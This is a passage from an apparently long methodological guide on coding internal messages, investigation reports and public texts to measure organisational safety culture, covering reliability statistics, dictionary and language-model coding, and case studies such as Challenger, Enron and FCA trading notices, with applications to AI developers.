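| Include | Replies that ridicule the concern or the person, change the subject, cite only schedule, cost or rank, or put the matter off until after the decision it was about |
| Exclude | Replies that give a checkable reason bearing on the hazard, even a weak one (code "answered with reasons"). Silence (code "unanswered"). Concerns about ordinary product faults or office safety. Remarks that their own writer plainly meant as a joke. |
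| Clear example | An engineer reports that the model wrote working malware in 4 of 50 tests. The product lead answers, "We've been through this. Thursday stands." |
| Close, but excluded | The lead answers that a filter now blocks those four prompts, and links to the results |
| Close, and included | The lead answers, "Great catch! Let's pick this up after launch" |
| If the outcome changes later | Keep the code and add "later acted on", with the date |
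| Record | The sentence that raises the concern, the sentence that dismisses it, the dates, each writer's team and seniority, and any doubts the coder has |

The rule about reasons is the hardest to get right. Few coders can judge whether a filter blocks a prompt, so the entry requires only a reason that somebody could check. Coders will apply this fairly consistently, but they will miss a manager who is good at producing technical excuses. An engineer could later review a sample of the "answered with reasons" threads to see how often that happened.

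Coders rely heavily on the rules for close cases in any codebook. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) includes one for refugees who cannot get medical treatment because of who they are. Coders had to mark discrimination as the main need, because an aid agency that read "medical treatment" would send the wrong help.

### The pilot, double coding and disagreement

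Under the rule on postponement, the manager who thanked his engineer, kept the Thursday launch and put her concern on next month's agenda counts as having dismissed it. But he also offered to stop the launch if she found clear proof, so one coder might decide that he addressed the substance of her concern and another that he brushed it off. A pilot is meant to catch such cases early. Two coders apply the draft codebook to a few dozen threads, compare results and rewrite the rules that led them to disagree.

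The pilot threads should stay out of the main sample, because rules tuned on a set of texts will seem more reliable on those texts than they really are. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, when they prepared a model to code 72 interviews with mathematics teachers. They developed the instructions on 12 transcripts, required a minimum level of agreement with human experts before going on, and ran the main test on the other 60.

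In the main round, at least two people code the same threads independently. Ideally they don't know how each launch turned out, since a concern seems more serious to someone who knows an accident followed. They then discuss their disagreements, or a third person decides. In the study by Marston and colleagues, two coders disagreed about the main need in 5.3 per cent of transcripts, and a lead researcher settled those cases after reading both coders' reasons.

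Studies should report the level of agreement between coders before they discuss their differences. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave when users push them, agreement between the author and a human coder on the code "warned" rose from 0.26 before adjudication to 0.80 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the two reached the higher figure by talking, it doesn't show that a third person could get the same results from the codebook.

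### How much of the agreement is luck

That scale is Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two coders. It compares the agreement they reached with the agreement that chance would have produced:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random, using each code as often as they actually did. Kappa is 0 when the coders agree only as often as they would by chance.

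Suppose two coders go through 200 invented messages, each shown with enough of its thread to judge it.

| | Coder B: dismissal | Coder B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: dismissal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coder A: not | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 180 messages, so p_o is 0.90. Each calls one message in ten a dismissal. By chance they would both say "dismissal" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the messages and both say "not a dismissal" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes p_e 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

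For this purpose, the kappa of 0.44 is a better guide than the raw agreement of 90 per cent. Two people who each marked one message in ten at random would agree on 82 per cent by chance, mostly on messages that neither had marked. The coders agreed on only 10 of the 30 messages that at least one of them called a dismissal. The same 20 disagreements would matter less if dismissals were common. With 90 messages that both coders marked and 90 that neither did, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80.

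This also happens in practice. For one of the mathematical themes that Tang and colleagues coded, the model and the experts agreed on 93 per cent of transcripts, but kappa was 0.20. They also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one category dominates. For the 200 invented messages, AC1 is 0.88. That is little reassurance for an assessor who plans to publish the number of dismissals, because the coders still disagree about two thirds of the candidates.

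Krippendorff's alpha turns the comparison round and measures disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement the coders showed and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing codes, and on an ordered scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. But it doesn't solve the problem with rare codes. For the invented messages it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Marston and colleagues use Krippendorff's cut-offs, under which 0.80 or more is reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions. The invented coders fall below both cut-offs, and below the threshold of 0.61 that Tang and colleagues set for their pilot. The estimate is also rough because there are only 200 messages, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7.

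After a result like this, the team can review the 20 disputed messages, clarify the rule that caused most of the disputes and try again on new material. It can also test the coders on a sample with more dismissals, so that the estimate depends on more than a handful of cases. Kappa will be higher in that sample partly because dismissals are less rare there, so the figure doesn't apply to the archive as a whole.

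### From codes to a profile

Miller and colleagues advise reading all the passages under one code together, while keeping their original contexts in mind. This often shows that the code covers two different things, and sometimes that two codes should be merged. For example, "dismissed" might include both managers who cite the launch date and researchers who mock worries from outside their field. A single count would hide this difference, even though the two problems would need different remedies.

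The profile should report outcomes alongside the number of concerns raised. If one team dismissed 4 of 40 concerns and another dismissed 4 of 10, the second team's dismissal rate is four times as high. People on the second team may also have stopped mentioning small worries, which would make the first team's 40 concerns the more reassuring figure. The profile should also include how long each change took and quotations that let readers judge the coding.

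The guide then compares the texts with other sources. In its worked example, staff gave their lowest survey rating to the statement that the organisation deals with safety problems promptly. Managers said that they encouraged reporting and were frustrated by ageing infrastructure. Focus groups said that simple problems got fixed, while complicated or expensive ones went into a "black-hole". An analyst could test that last claim directly by coding the repair tickets and comparing how long the cheap and expensive ones stayed open.

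The authors also recommend a diagram that arranges the themes into drivers and outcomes, because staff can quickly see whether it matches their experience. The arrows in such a diagram are hypotheses, since the coding can show that schedule pressure and the dismissals appear in the same threads but not that the pressure caused the dismissals.

### Dictionaries and word embeddings

The guide estimates that coding a page by hand takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 10,000 pages could take up to 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. To reduce this work, it describes a process in which people code a sample, a computer learns from it and codes some more, and people correct the errors. They repeat these steps until the computer is accurate enough to code the rest.

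In the oldest machine method, the researcher draws up a dictionary, a list of words for each category, and a program counts them. This takes little effort, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same answer. But general-purpose dictionaries work poorly on specialised texts. In WordNet, a large database of English, the only synonym for "offshore" is "seaward", which is little help when executives use the word to mean outsourcing. At an AI company, "alignment" might refer to a model's values, the position of a button or agreement among staff.

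In *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2021) built their dictionary from the texts they were scoring, 209,480 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and take questions from analysts. They scored companies on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. To build the dictionary, they used a word embedding, which turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector) that summarises the words found near it, so words that appear near similar words get similar vectors.

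The 2018 draft by Li and colleagues shows how word vectors measure similarity with a small example. It counts how often "share", "fruitful", "joint", "oversight" and "proper" occur near three other words. "Collective" gets the vector [4, 5, 5, 0, 1], "partnership" gets [3, 6, 7, 0, 0] and "governance" gets [0, 0, 1, 10, 9]. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. This is 77 / (8.19 × 9.70), or 0.97, for "collective" and "partnership", and 0.13 for "collective" and "governance".

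To measure teamwork, the researchers started with the seed words "collaboration" and "cooperation". They took the 20 words nearest to each, then the 20 nearest to each of those, and kept the words closest to the average of the two seeds, up to 500. After automatic filtering, they removed about 15 per cent of the entries in the lists for all five values by hand. A company's teamwork score is the share of words in the question-and-answer part of its calls that are on the list, averaged over three years. The researchers chose that part because lawyers have less chance to script it.

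They also checked the scores against outside markers, which many users of dictionary methods neglect. If the scores are valid, companies with high innovation scores should tend to file more patents and spend more on research, and companies with high integrity scores should restate their accounts less often. In the draft, the scores correlated with such markers. A safety score would also need outside markers, but these are harder to find, because a company with few recorded incidents may be safe or may not record them.

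Even a well-validated dictionary measures only how much people talk about something. "Safety can't wait for launch" and "Launch can't wait for safety" contain the same words, so they get the same score. The method also ignores who replied to whom. It could reveal a useful trend, such as talk of testing at an AI developer falling by half in a year, but it could not identify a single dismissed concern.

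### Language models as coders

A large language model can read a whole thread and apply a codebook written in ordinary English. In *From transcript to insights* (2025), Steijn, van de Loo and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO tried one on safety culture interviews, though they asked it for summaries rather than codes. The interviews, each lasting an hour or more, came from two geothermal energy organisations, 7 from one and 10 from the other. The Dutch mining regulator paid for the study. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 and instructed it not to interpret. It first summarised each interview under 14 themes, such as leadership and learning from incidents, listing what was going well and what could improve. It then merged the summaries into one report per organisation and cited the interviews behind each claim.

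The researchers compared the model's output with the work of interviewers who had on average 14 years of experience with the method. For four of the themes, the summaries covered 42 of the 44 statements in the interviewers' notes (95 per cent). The merged report covered only 27 of 42 (64 per cent). When the team ran the procedure again on the same transcripts, 76 per cent of the claims in the two reports matched. Reports on the two organisations overlapped by only 27 per cent, so the model was not just producing boilerplate. The team tried to trace 34 claims to the transcripts and succeeded with 32. The other two were not false, but they were conclusions that no interviewee had stated, and the prompt had forbidden such conclusions.

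The drop from 95 to 64 per cent matters most for anyone planning to use the method on messages. Steijn and colleagues suggest that two rounds of interpretation moved the model further from the human reading, and that the interviewers listed practical examples separately while the model did not. They also warn that models may overrate what people repeat and undervalue rare but meaningful statements. A rare statement may be the most important one in a safety archive, which is a reason to have a model code every thread and keep the codes instead of asking it to summarise the whole archive. The team next wants the model to place organisations on the ladder from pathological to generative. These results give little support for that step, because the study tested only whether o1 could report what people said, not whether it could judge their organisations.

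The finance group that built the embedding dictionary has since moved to language models, in *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2026). According to a draft from January 2025, they had GPT-4o mini sort passages from stock analysts' reports into six types of culture and extract what the analysts saw as its causes and effects. On 200 hand-labelled passages, the model was right about the type of culture 98.5 per cent of the time, about effects 91 per cent and about causes 84 per cent. The team also applied the method to earnings calls and employee reviews. Managers and analysts most often named business strategy as the driver of cultural change, while employees named the management team, a difference that even perfect coding of the managers' messages alone would have missed.

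Several studies from 2026 compare models with human coders, and their results differ a good deal. Marston and colleagues ran 46 model configurations on 150 transcripts in which imaginary refugees described their needs. Thirty-two reached an alpha of at least 0.80 against the human standard. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922, close to the 0.938 between the two human coders, while the worst, Mistral Large 3, scored 0.169. Settings also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.606 without its reasoning mode and 0.815 with it. The study is a preprint, and its task was easier than coding a company's chat archive because each transcript had one main need and there were only nine categories to choose from.

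Liu and colleagues set a harder test, using real messages and 72 codes that could apply in any combination. They measured overlap as the number of codes two coders had both assigned to a message, divided by the number that either had assigned, so agreement that a code was absent did not count. Overlap was 0.52 between human coders but only 0.30 between humans and models, so the models failed by the usual standard. The researchers then showed pairs of codings to an expert who didn't know which came from a person. When the expert preferred one coding in a human-model pair, it was the human's in 51.5 per cent of cases and the model's in 48.5 per cent.

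The human coders therefore sometimes agreed because they had made the same mistake. For several codes they had all been too cautious, and the expert preferred the models' readings. The expert preferred the human readings for codes that depend on an intention the writer never states. In disputed cases over the code for teaching that adapts to pupils' levels, the expert backed 86 per cent of human decisions to apply it and 27 per cent of the models'. "Dismissed" probably also depends on unstated intention, at least when the reply is polite. However, there was only one expert, and another might have sided with the cautious humans.

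The codebook affects the results at least as much as the model does. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, six model coders using marker rules written before the codebook agreed with the author at kappas between 0.68 and 0.81. With the full codebook, the range on the same 198 transcripts was 0.84 to 0.91. Tang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 with piloted instructions, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with unpiloted ones. They also had the model code each transcript ten times so that people could review the cases where the codes differed, though this misses any error the model repeats in all ten runs.

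Rare codes cause more trouble for a machine than for a pair of careful readers, because the machine is applied to every thread. Suppose 200 of 20,000 threads contain a dismissal, and a model catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 3 per cent of the rest. It will flag 180 real dismissals and 594 false ones. A model that most people would call accurate would therefore give a count of 774, nearly four times the true number. The same model would still be very useful as a first filter, because people could read 774 threads instead of 20,000 and check a random sample of the others to estimate how many dismissals it had missed.

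### When the developer's own model does the coding

An AI developer that wants to study its own messages can code them with its own model, which is capable of the task and keeps confidential text inside the company. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company's own product is assessing it. The developer trained the model, perhaps on material that presents the developer as careful, and the model might rate an ambiguous reply from one of the developer's managers more favourably than the same reply from a rival's. The developer also writes the prompt, picks the version, and can run several versions before choosing which results to show, so part of the conflict would remain even if the model had no bias.

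Direct evidence on the size of the problem is thin. *Conduct Under Pressure* raises a related question, whether its results could come from model coders reading transcripts by models of their own family. Marston and colleagues disclosed two conflicts in their study. Most of them work for or have ties to KoboToolbox, which offers AI-assisted coding on its data platform, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, had also written the transcripts. They kept the people who set the human standard out of the prompt design, reported all 46 results and looked for features in the transcripts that might favour Claude, but found none. An AI developer that codes its own messages could at least disclose its conflicts and take similar precautions.

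Using a competitor's model also has drawbacks. A company is very unlikely to send its internal messages to a rival's servers, and the rival's model might be biased against the company. Open-weight models avoid the first problem because an assessor can download them and run them on private machines, and Marston and colleagues recommend them for sensitive humanitarian data. Two of these models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, did well in the researchers' test, with alphas of about 0.87. They come from OpenAI and Google, so they would be awkward choices for assessing either company.

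Three models from three developers do not count as three independent coders. The five models that Liu and colleagues compared overlapped with each other at 0.37 to 0.68, above their 0.30 overlap with human coders, which suggests that models interpret text in similar ways. Even when all five models assigned a code, the human coders had assigned it only 63 per cent of the time.

An assessor can test whether a model favours its developer by changing the names in several hundred threads. The assessor replaces the names of the company, its products and its staff with those of a competitor, then has the model code both versions. If the model finds 40 dismissals under the developer's name and 60 under the competitor's, it is unsuitable for this job. If the numbers match, the assessor has ruled out a bias that depends on names, though the model may still recognise its developer from the projects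 that people discuss.

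## Coding investigation reports and archives after failures

Outsiders can seldom read an organisation's internal texts while things are going well. After a disaster or a scandal, official investigators can demand the texts, question the people who wrote them and publish their findings. Researchers who study safety culture through documents have therefore often studied failures. Some have coded the investigators' reports, and others have examined the emails and engineering records that the investigators collected.

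### Fines for trading misconduct

In *Safety culture in financial trading*, Leaver and Reader (2017) tested whether safety culture categories from industries such as rail and nuclear power could explain misconduct in banks. They chose ten Final Notices about trading departments, with fines from £5.6 million to £222 million. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issues these notices to explain why it has penalised a firm. The offences included rogue trading, misreported transactions and the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The ten notices cover six banks, and three concern UBS, so the cases are not fully independent.

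The codebook came from ten empirical studies and three literature reviews. It had five broad dimensions, divided into 25 narrower categories. Leaver coded all ten notices and Reader coded five of them as a check.

| Dimension | Kappa | What the coders found in the notices |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | 0.80 | Managers scrutinised trading strategy too little, in all ten cases |
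| Rules and regulations | 0.67 | Support staff lacked the knowledge to challenge traders, for instance at UBS |
| Organisational communication | 0.62 | Difficulty in speaking up helped errors to persist, in eight cases |
| Systems | 0.53 | Complex, fragmented systems for monitoring trades, across the ten cases |
| Risk management | 0.26 | The bank failed to recognise or deal with incidents, in about eight cases |

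The authors call this agreement good overall, but they also report that it was consistently low for the narrower categories. That weakens their most interesting result. "Ability to speak up" is one of the narrower categories, and it was the most common of them, at 23 per cent. (They call this a share of the cases, but with ten cases it must be a share of something else, probably coded passages.)

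Coders might disagree about one of Leaver and Reader's examples. The notice on Barclays quotes the remark "if you breathe a word of this I'm not telling you anything else", which they treat as a sign that staff could not speak up. The remark shows secrecy, but wanting to keep a scheme quiet is different from being afraid to report a danger. A codebook with exclusion rules would separate the two.

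Leaver and Reader also added incentives to their codebook, because all ten FCA notices described incentives that discouraged the proper handling of risk. In the LIBOR case, senior managers commonly based bonuses and promotions on the size of a trader's book. Safety culture schemes usually leave incentives out, perhaps because bonuses matter less in other dangerous industries. An assessor would also need to include incentives when studying an AI developer whose staff own shares in it.

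The paper is less careful about categories that rarely appeared, such as staff confidence in safety. It suggests that these may matter less in finance and that researchers could drop them or test them by other means, such as interviews. Testing them by other means is much better than dropping them. A regulator writing a Final Notice has to establish that a firm broke the rules, and low staff confidence breaks no rule, so the FCA had little reason to mention it.

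### Causal and corrective culture

A list of dimensions also leaves out the order of events, including which failure created a problem and which left it in place. At JPMorgan, traders mispriced their positions at management's direction to make the published losses look smaller. When managers later discovered how large the positions had become, they let the traders increase them further instead of immediately asking for a reduction.

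Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2021), in *Causal and corrective organisational culture*, systematically reviewed 74 case study articles on culture and institutional failure, covering both accidents and ethical scandals. They coded the cultural factors that the articles blamed and found 23 common ones, which tended to occur in the same order. From this they developed a theory that distinguishes causal culture from corrective culture. Causal culture comes first and produces the harmful practices, through poor priorities, ineffective management or inadequate training. Corrective culture then determines whether the problem is fixed. In most cases people had a chance to fix it but did not, for example because managers did not respond to what employees told them.

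Largely the same factors appeared in safety failures and ethics failures, which helps to justify applying lessons from banks to an engineering company. However, managers who did not listen to warnings appeared more often in failures that killed people. Ignored warnings may be deadlier than other faults, but investigators also search harder for ignored warnings when people have died.

Hald and colleagues add that most of the factors match those in survey-based models of safety culture and ethical culture. This is weaker support than it seems, because they selected articles that used culture to explain a failure, and people who write such articles have usually read about those models. The 74 articles also may not describe 74 different failures, since many authors write about the same famous disasters.

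In a later article, *Problems in dealing with problems* (2025), Hald, Gillespie and Reader split corrective culture into identification (noticing a problem), interpretation (understanding what it means) and action (responding in a way that prevents harm). They used automated text analysis and close reading to examine 54 British public inquiries published between 1990 and 2020. In their account, the three elements form a "corrective loop", and malfunctions at many points in the organisation can break it, letting the original problem grow until the institution fails.

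In an invented case, a tester at an AI company finds that a new model sometimes deletes users' files. Her team blames a quirk of the test machine and closes the ticket. Two other teams see the same thing, reach the same conclusion and close their tickets too. Nobody has behaved outrageously, but the model ships with the fault. Fixing only this fault would leave the company just as likely to miss the next one. Hald and colleagues think an organisation needs "double-loop learning", in which strong and unambiguous feedback forces people to address how they handle problems. Here, the company would have to ask why three teams explained away the same result.

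A warning and the reply to it are easier to find in text than a general attitude such as "commitment to safety", which a coder has to infer from tone and choice of topic across several messages. A second coder can also check the warning and reply. Silence is easier to interpret after a warning than in a team's minutes, because the coder knows where to look for a reply.

These advantages depend on complete threads and vary across the three elements. A bug report shows identification, and a changed launch date shows action. Interpretation is the hardest to code because people often settle what a problem means in conversation and write down only the result.

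### What Vaughan found in NASA's archive

The best-known study of a failed organisation's records, on the space shuttle Challenger, also centred on interpretation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-ring seals failed in a joint of a booster rocket. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had objected to the launch because of the cold. They advised against flying below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and at liftoff it was 36°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, had overruled them.

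The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found that O-rings had been damaged on shuttle flights for years, that NASA was under severe pressure to keep to its schedule, and that managers had not told their superiors about the engineers' objections. It also identified several occasions, including two in 1985, when managers seemed to have broken NASA's own rules. The press concluded that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. This explanation fits what Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls the amoral calculator model, which traces misconduct to individual decision-makers who weigh what they would gain from a violation against what they could lose.

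The sociologist Diane Vaughan also believed this at first. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she changed her mind. She was writing a book that compared corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and wanted to add a case of misconduct by a complex organisation that did not seek profit. NASA looked ideal, and she expected to need one chapter.

Vaughan's definition of misconduct required a broken rule, so she investigated the three most controversial violations that the commission had alleged. She traced them from the first volume of the commission's report to the transcripts of its hearings, and then to NASA's documents on procedure. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the alleged violations complied fully with NASA's rules. She told Columbia Magazine that when she read an exchange between a commission member and a NASA manager, she saw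 that the commission did not understand the terms NASA people used, and so had misunderstood how they made decisions.

She abandoned her hypothesis and widened the search from the eve of the launch to every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, which the commission had used its legal powers to obtain. They also held about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Through a freedom of information request, she obtained the engineers' risk assessments for all shuttle launches. She also questioned people who had taken part in the decisions, many of them repeatedly.

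The interview transcripts were important because nearly 60 per cent of the people in them had never testified before the commission. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan notes that the hearings under-represented working engineers. The commission and journalists had mostly ignored Leon Ray, the person at NASA who had most to do with the booster joints. A researcher who coded only the public testimony would have had too little evidence from the people who knew the seals best.

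In the wider record, Vaughan found an organisation that had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it. Engineers could not watch the O-rings during a flight, so they could only predict how the seals would behave, examine them afterwards, work out the cause of any damage and fix it. One fix was a heat-resistant putty that acted as an extra sealant. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work, and people at NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. When Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold, they did not have enough data to persuade managers who had seen this pattern for years.

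Vaughan named the process the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept as normal what outsiders would regard as a departure from safe practice, and each acceptance makes the next one easier. She concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct. The openness of the records supports her, because people who knowingly break rules tend to keep it out of the files, but she could trace in nearly a decade of NASA's own paperwork how its staff had come to see the risk as they did.

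Her explanation is in some ways more worrying than the one it replaced, because an organisation can dismiss managers who cheat, but the normalisation of deviance can happen among conscientious people who fill in every form. In her account, schedule pressure also helped make each acceptance easier.

The case shows that a coder can reliably apply a code such as "rule broken" only if they have the rules that applied on the day and know what the staff meant by their terms. Normalisation will also rarely show in a single document, because each risk assessment can look reasonable by itself. To find it, a coder has to follow one fault through successive decisions and note when the words for it change, for example when an "anomaly" becomes a "known issue" and then is no longer mentioned.

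The third concerns Hald's loop. NASA's staff repeatedly noticed damage after flights and acted on it, so a coder who recorded only whether each problem got a response would have rated NASA highly. The loop failed at interpretation because people took each safe return as evidence that they had understood the fault. The coder therefore also needs to ask whether a response removed the problem or only allowed the next launch to go ahead.

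Vaughan's method has weaknesses. She read the archive alone, without a fixed codebook or a second coder, so nobody can calculate how far another reader would have agreed with her. People at NASA also had good reason to tell her that they had followed the rules. Her main protection was analytic induction, which means looking for evidence against the current explanation and revising it when there is some. She can show that she did this more clearly than most researchers can, because she gave up the hypothesis that had brought her to the case.

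### Studying only failures

The case articles, public inquiries and studies of trading misconduct all start from organisations that failed. This is a serious limitation, and a larger sample of failures would not remove it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 companies suffer a disaster and that 9 of the 10 had ignored a warning. If 891 of the other 990 had also ignored one, the proportion is 90 per cent in both groups, and an assessor can infer nothing about the danger from an ignored warning. If only 99 of the 990 had, companies that ignore warnings are about 74 times as likely to suffer a disaster as those that don't. Someone who studies only the ten disasters can't distinguish these two cases, because nine of the ten companies ignored a warning in both.

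The point applies to a popular lesson from British scandals, that "someone knew". The lesson may well be right, although in an organisation with thousands of staff, somebody has worried about almost everything, including the many things that turned out fine. After inquiries into the Grenfell fire, infected blood and the Post Office, the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life published a review of early warning signs and stated the lesson in the title of a blog post, CSPL's *When something goes wrong, it is often the case that 'someone knew'* (2025). A law firm's summary, DWF's *Early warning signs*, lists failure to listen to and act on concerns first among the committee's nine recurring themes.

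The choice of cases also partly determines the findings. Hald and colleagues study avoidable failures, which by definition somebody could have prevented, so it is unsurprising that people in most of the cases had a chance to act. The findings on how people missed that chance are more informative, because they don't follow from the definition.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more predictable once it has happened, causes a different problem. Before a launch, people can't tell which warnings will matter. Investigators start from the accident and work back to the warnings that preceded it, leaving out the worries that came to nothing, so the warnings in their report look clearer than they did at the time.

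A coder who works from such a report may also be coding the investigators' theory. In its notice on UBS, the FCA wrote that "There was a culture of helping the traders to clear breaks" (discrepancies in the records). Someone who codes that sentence as evidence about culture has recorded the regulator's conclusion, and two coders could agree on it perfectly without learning anything more about UBS. Leaver and Reader call the notices unbiased in a footnote, but acknowledge in the study's limitations that their accuracy is hard to confirm.

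The same doubt applies to health care. *NHS inquiries and the problem of culture* examines why inquiries into British hospital scandals, from Bristol to Morecambe Bay, have repeatedly found culture to be the cause. Culture may have been the cause every time, or the people who run inquiries may have learned to expect it. No amount of coding of their reports could show which explanation is right.

The Columbia investigation is an even clearer case. NASA lost this second shuttle in 2003, after foam damaged its wing during launch, and the investigation board's findings echoed those on Challenger. But Vaughan recalls in *NASA Revisited* that she testified before the board, then joined it as a consultant and staff researcher and wrote a chapter of its report. If a researcher codes that report and finds support for Vaughan's theory, some of that support comes from Vaughan herself.

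### Warnings from before the outcome

The best reply to the hindsight objection is to code texts that people wrote before they knew the outcome. Hald (2023) did this in her doctoral thesis, *Corrective culture*, coding 11,004 emails that employees sent to their superiors at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Employees commonly raised concerns before the collapse, so an assessor who counted only the concerns would have thought Enron healthy, but they were often misinformed and rarely got a response. Hald argues that research on speaking up tends to divide staff too simply into those who raise concerns and those who stay silent.

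In the same thesis, Hald used a dictionary method to analyse 93 witness statements to a public inquiry, all written after the failure. She concludes that faults in corrective culture can outlast a disaster because those involved do not see or do not accept their part in it. Witnesses who expect blame have reason to deny a part they privately recognise, so the statements are better evidence of what people will admit than of what they have learned. The writers of the Enron emails had no inquiry to prepare for, so the emails do not have this problem.

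Knowing about a failure can still bias how coders read texts written before it. Anyone who codes Enron's emails knows that the company collapsed, and may see alarm in a routine query about an account. A team can reduce this effect by removing names, dates and mentions of later events, and by mixing in similar emails from a company that did not collapse. Coders then judge each warning and reply without being told which company it came from. Some will still recognise an organisation as notorious as Enron.

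The comparison emails would also address the problem of selection, which early texts alone do not. Enron's emails became public because the company failed. Hald's finding that concerns rarely got a response would mean little if senior managers everywhere ignore most of their email. Even without a second company, a researcher could compare how often Enron's managers answered routine requests and concerns from their staff. If they answered 60 per cent of the requests and 10 per cent of the concerns, the volume of email would not easily explain the low rate for concerns.

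Vaughan's reconstruction is closer to a fair sample than the coded inquiries are, although she chose NASA because of an accident. It covers years of earlier decisions about the same seals, made before flights that returned safely. She could therefore see that the reasoning before the disaster resembled the reasoning before the successes, which investigators could not have seen by looking only at the final night.

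For an AI developer, an assessor could take every launch in a period and give coders the warnings that preceded each one, without telling them how the launch turned out. Nobody knows whether the gravest harms that staff at OpenAI and elsewhere have reportedly warned about will ever happen, so that outcome cannot influence the coders. For smaller harms, such as a model leaking customers' data after release, the outcome is known and the assessor would have to conceal it. If the coders could not tell the warnings that came before a leak from those that came before uneventful launches, it would be unfair to blame a manager for failing to do so at the time. The assessor could still fairly ask what the company did to find out which warnings were right.

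## Comparing text indicators across many organisations

Researchers can also avoid studying only failures by measuring many organisations at once, including those where nothing has gone wrong. This requires texts that every organisation produces in roughly the same form, which rules out most internal messages. Researchers have mainly used annual reports, transcripts of investor calls and employee reviews on Glassdoor. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies* (2019) recommends Glassdoor for this purpose, though Glassdoor co-published it. These sources usually reveal less than an engineer's ticket, but they cover hundreds of companies, so researchers can test whether differences in companies' texts are associated with differences in outcomes.

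### What an unobtrusive indicator is

*Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) defines an unobtrusive indicator as a single measure of an organisation's culture based on data that researchers collect without engaging employees. Examples include how often a company's annual report mentions innovation and whether its website supports work-life balance. The idea goes back to a 1966 book by Webb and colleagues, who wanted measures that do not alter what they measure. Staff who answer a safety survey know that somebody is interested in safety, and this may affect their answers, but it can't affect an email they sent two years earlier.

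However, texts that researchers collect unobtrusively aren't necessarily candid. Managers write annual reports to impress investors, whether or not a researcher ever reads them.

### Which indicators hold up

Reader and colleagues searched for articles on organisational culture up to the end of 2017. More than a thousand used surveys, and only 35 met the criteria for unobtrusive research. These contained 135 indicators from 16 kinds of data.

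The team then judged each indicator's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is named after. Two psychologists first decided independently whether each indicator reflected values shared by an identifiable group. They agreed on 87 per cent of the indicators, and a third psychologist settled the rest. This step eliminated 54 indicators. Lawsuits were excluded, for example, because they may reflect the values of the people who sue.

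The team graded the other 81 on the evidence in the original articles. An indicator was "good" if the article showed both that the measurement worked properly (for instance, that it agreed with other measures of the same thing) and that it was associated with a separate outcome, such as profits. It was "promising" if the article showed only one of these, and "low" if neither. Twelve indicators were good, 52 were promising and 17 were low. The team counted 48 per cent of all the indicators as good or promising, but the share varied greatly between sources.

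| Source | Whose values it is meant to show | Indicators | Good or promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' online reviews | Employees | 22 | 19 |
| Annual reports | Management | 15 | 10 |
| Organisations' websites | Management | 14 | 8 |
| Policies and codes of conduct | Management | 21 | 6 |
| Data on executives, such as their rewards | Management | 19 | 6 |
| Lawsuits | The entire organisation | 6 | 0 |
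| Employees' emails | Employees | 2 | 2 |

Reviews did well partly because many people write them, which makes it plausible that a pattern in them is widespread. Researchers had also tested whether the words they counted belonged together. They had done less of this testing on practices, such as policies and reward schemes. It was also often unclear whose values a practice represented. A company might pay large bonuses because its managers prize results, or because its rivals pay large bonuses.

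Practices may still be important despite their low grades. The review looked for shared values, which favours texts with many authors. A bonus scheme can affect how staff treat a deadline even if nobody outside the board shares the values behind it.

The review also contains very little about safety. None of its 35 articles used a model of safety culture. Integrity is probably the nearest theme. It had the most indicators (38), but none was good and only 14 were promising. All 12 good indicators concerned results, collaboration, customers or the treatment of staff.

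Emails are the source most like an AI developer's internal messages, but they supplied only two indicators. Both came from studies of American technology firms and measured how similar an employee's language was to that of colleagues. This similarity was associated with performance ratings and with whether people were forced out. The indicators measure how well employees fit in, which is not always good for safety. For example, employees who have all learned to call a serious fault a "known issue" will use very similar language.

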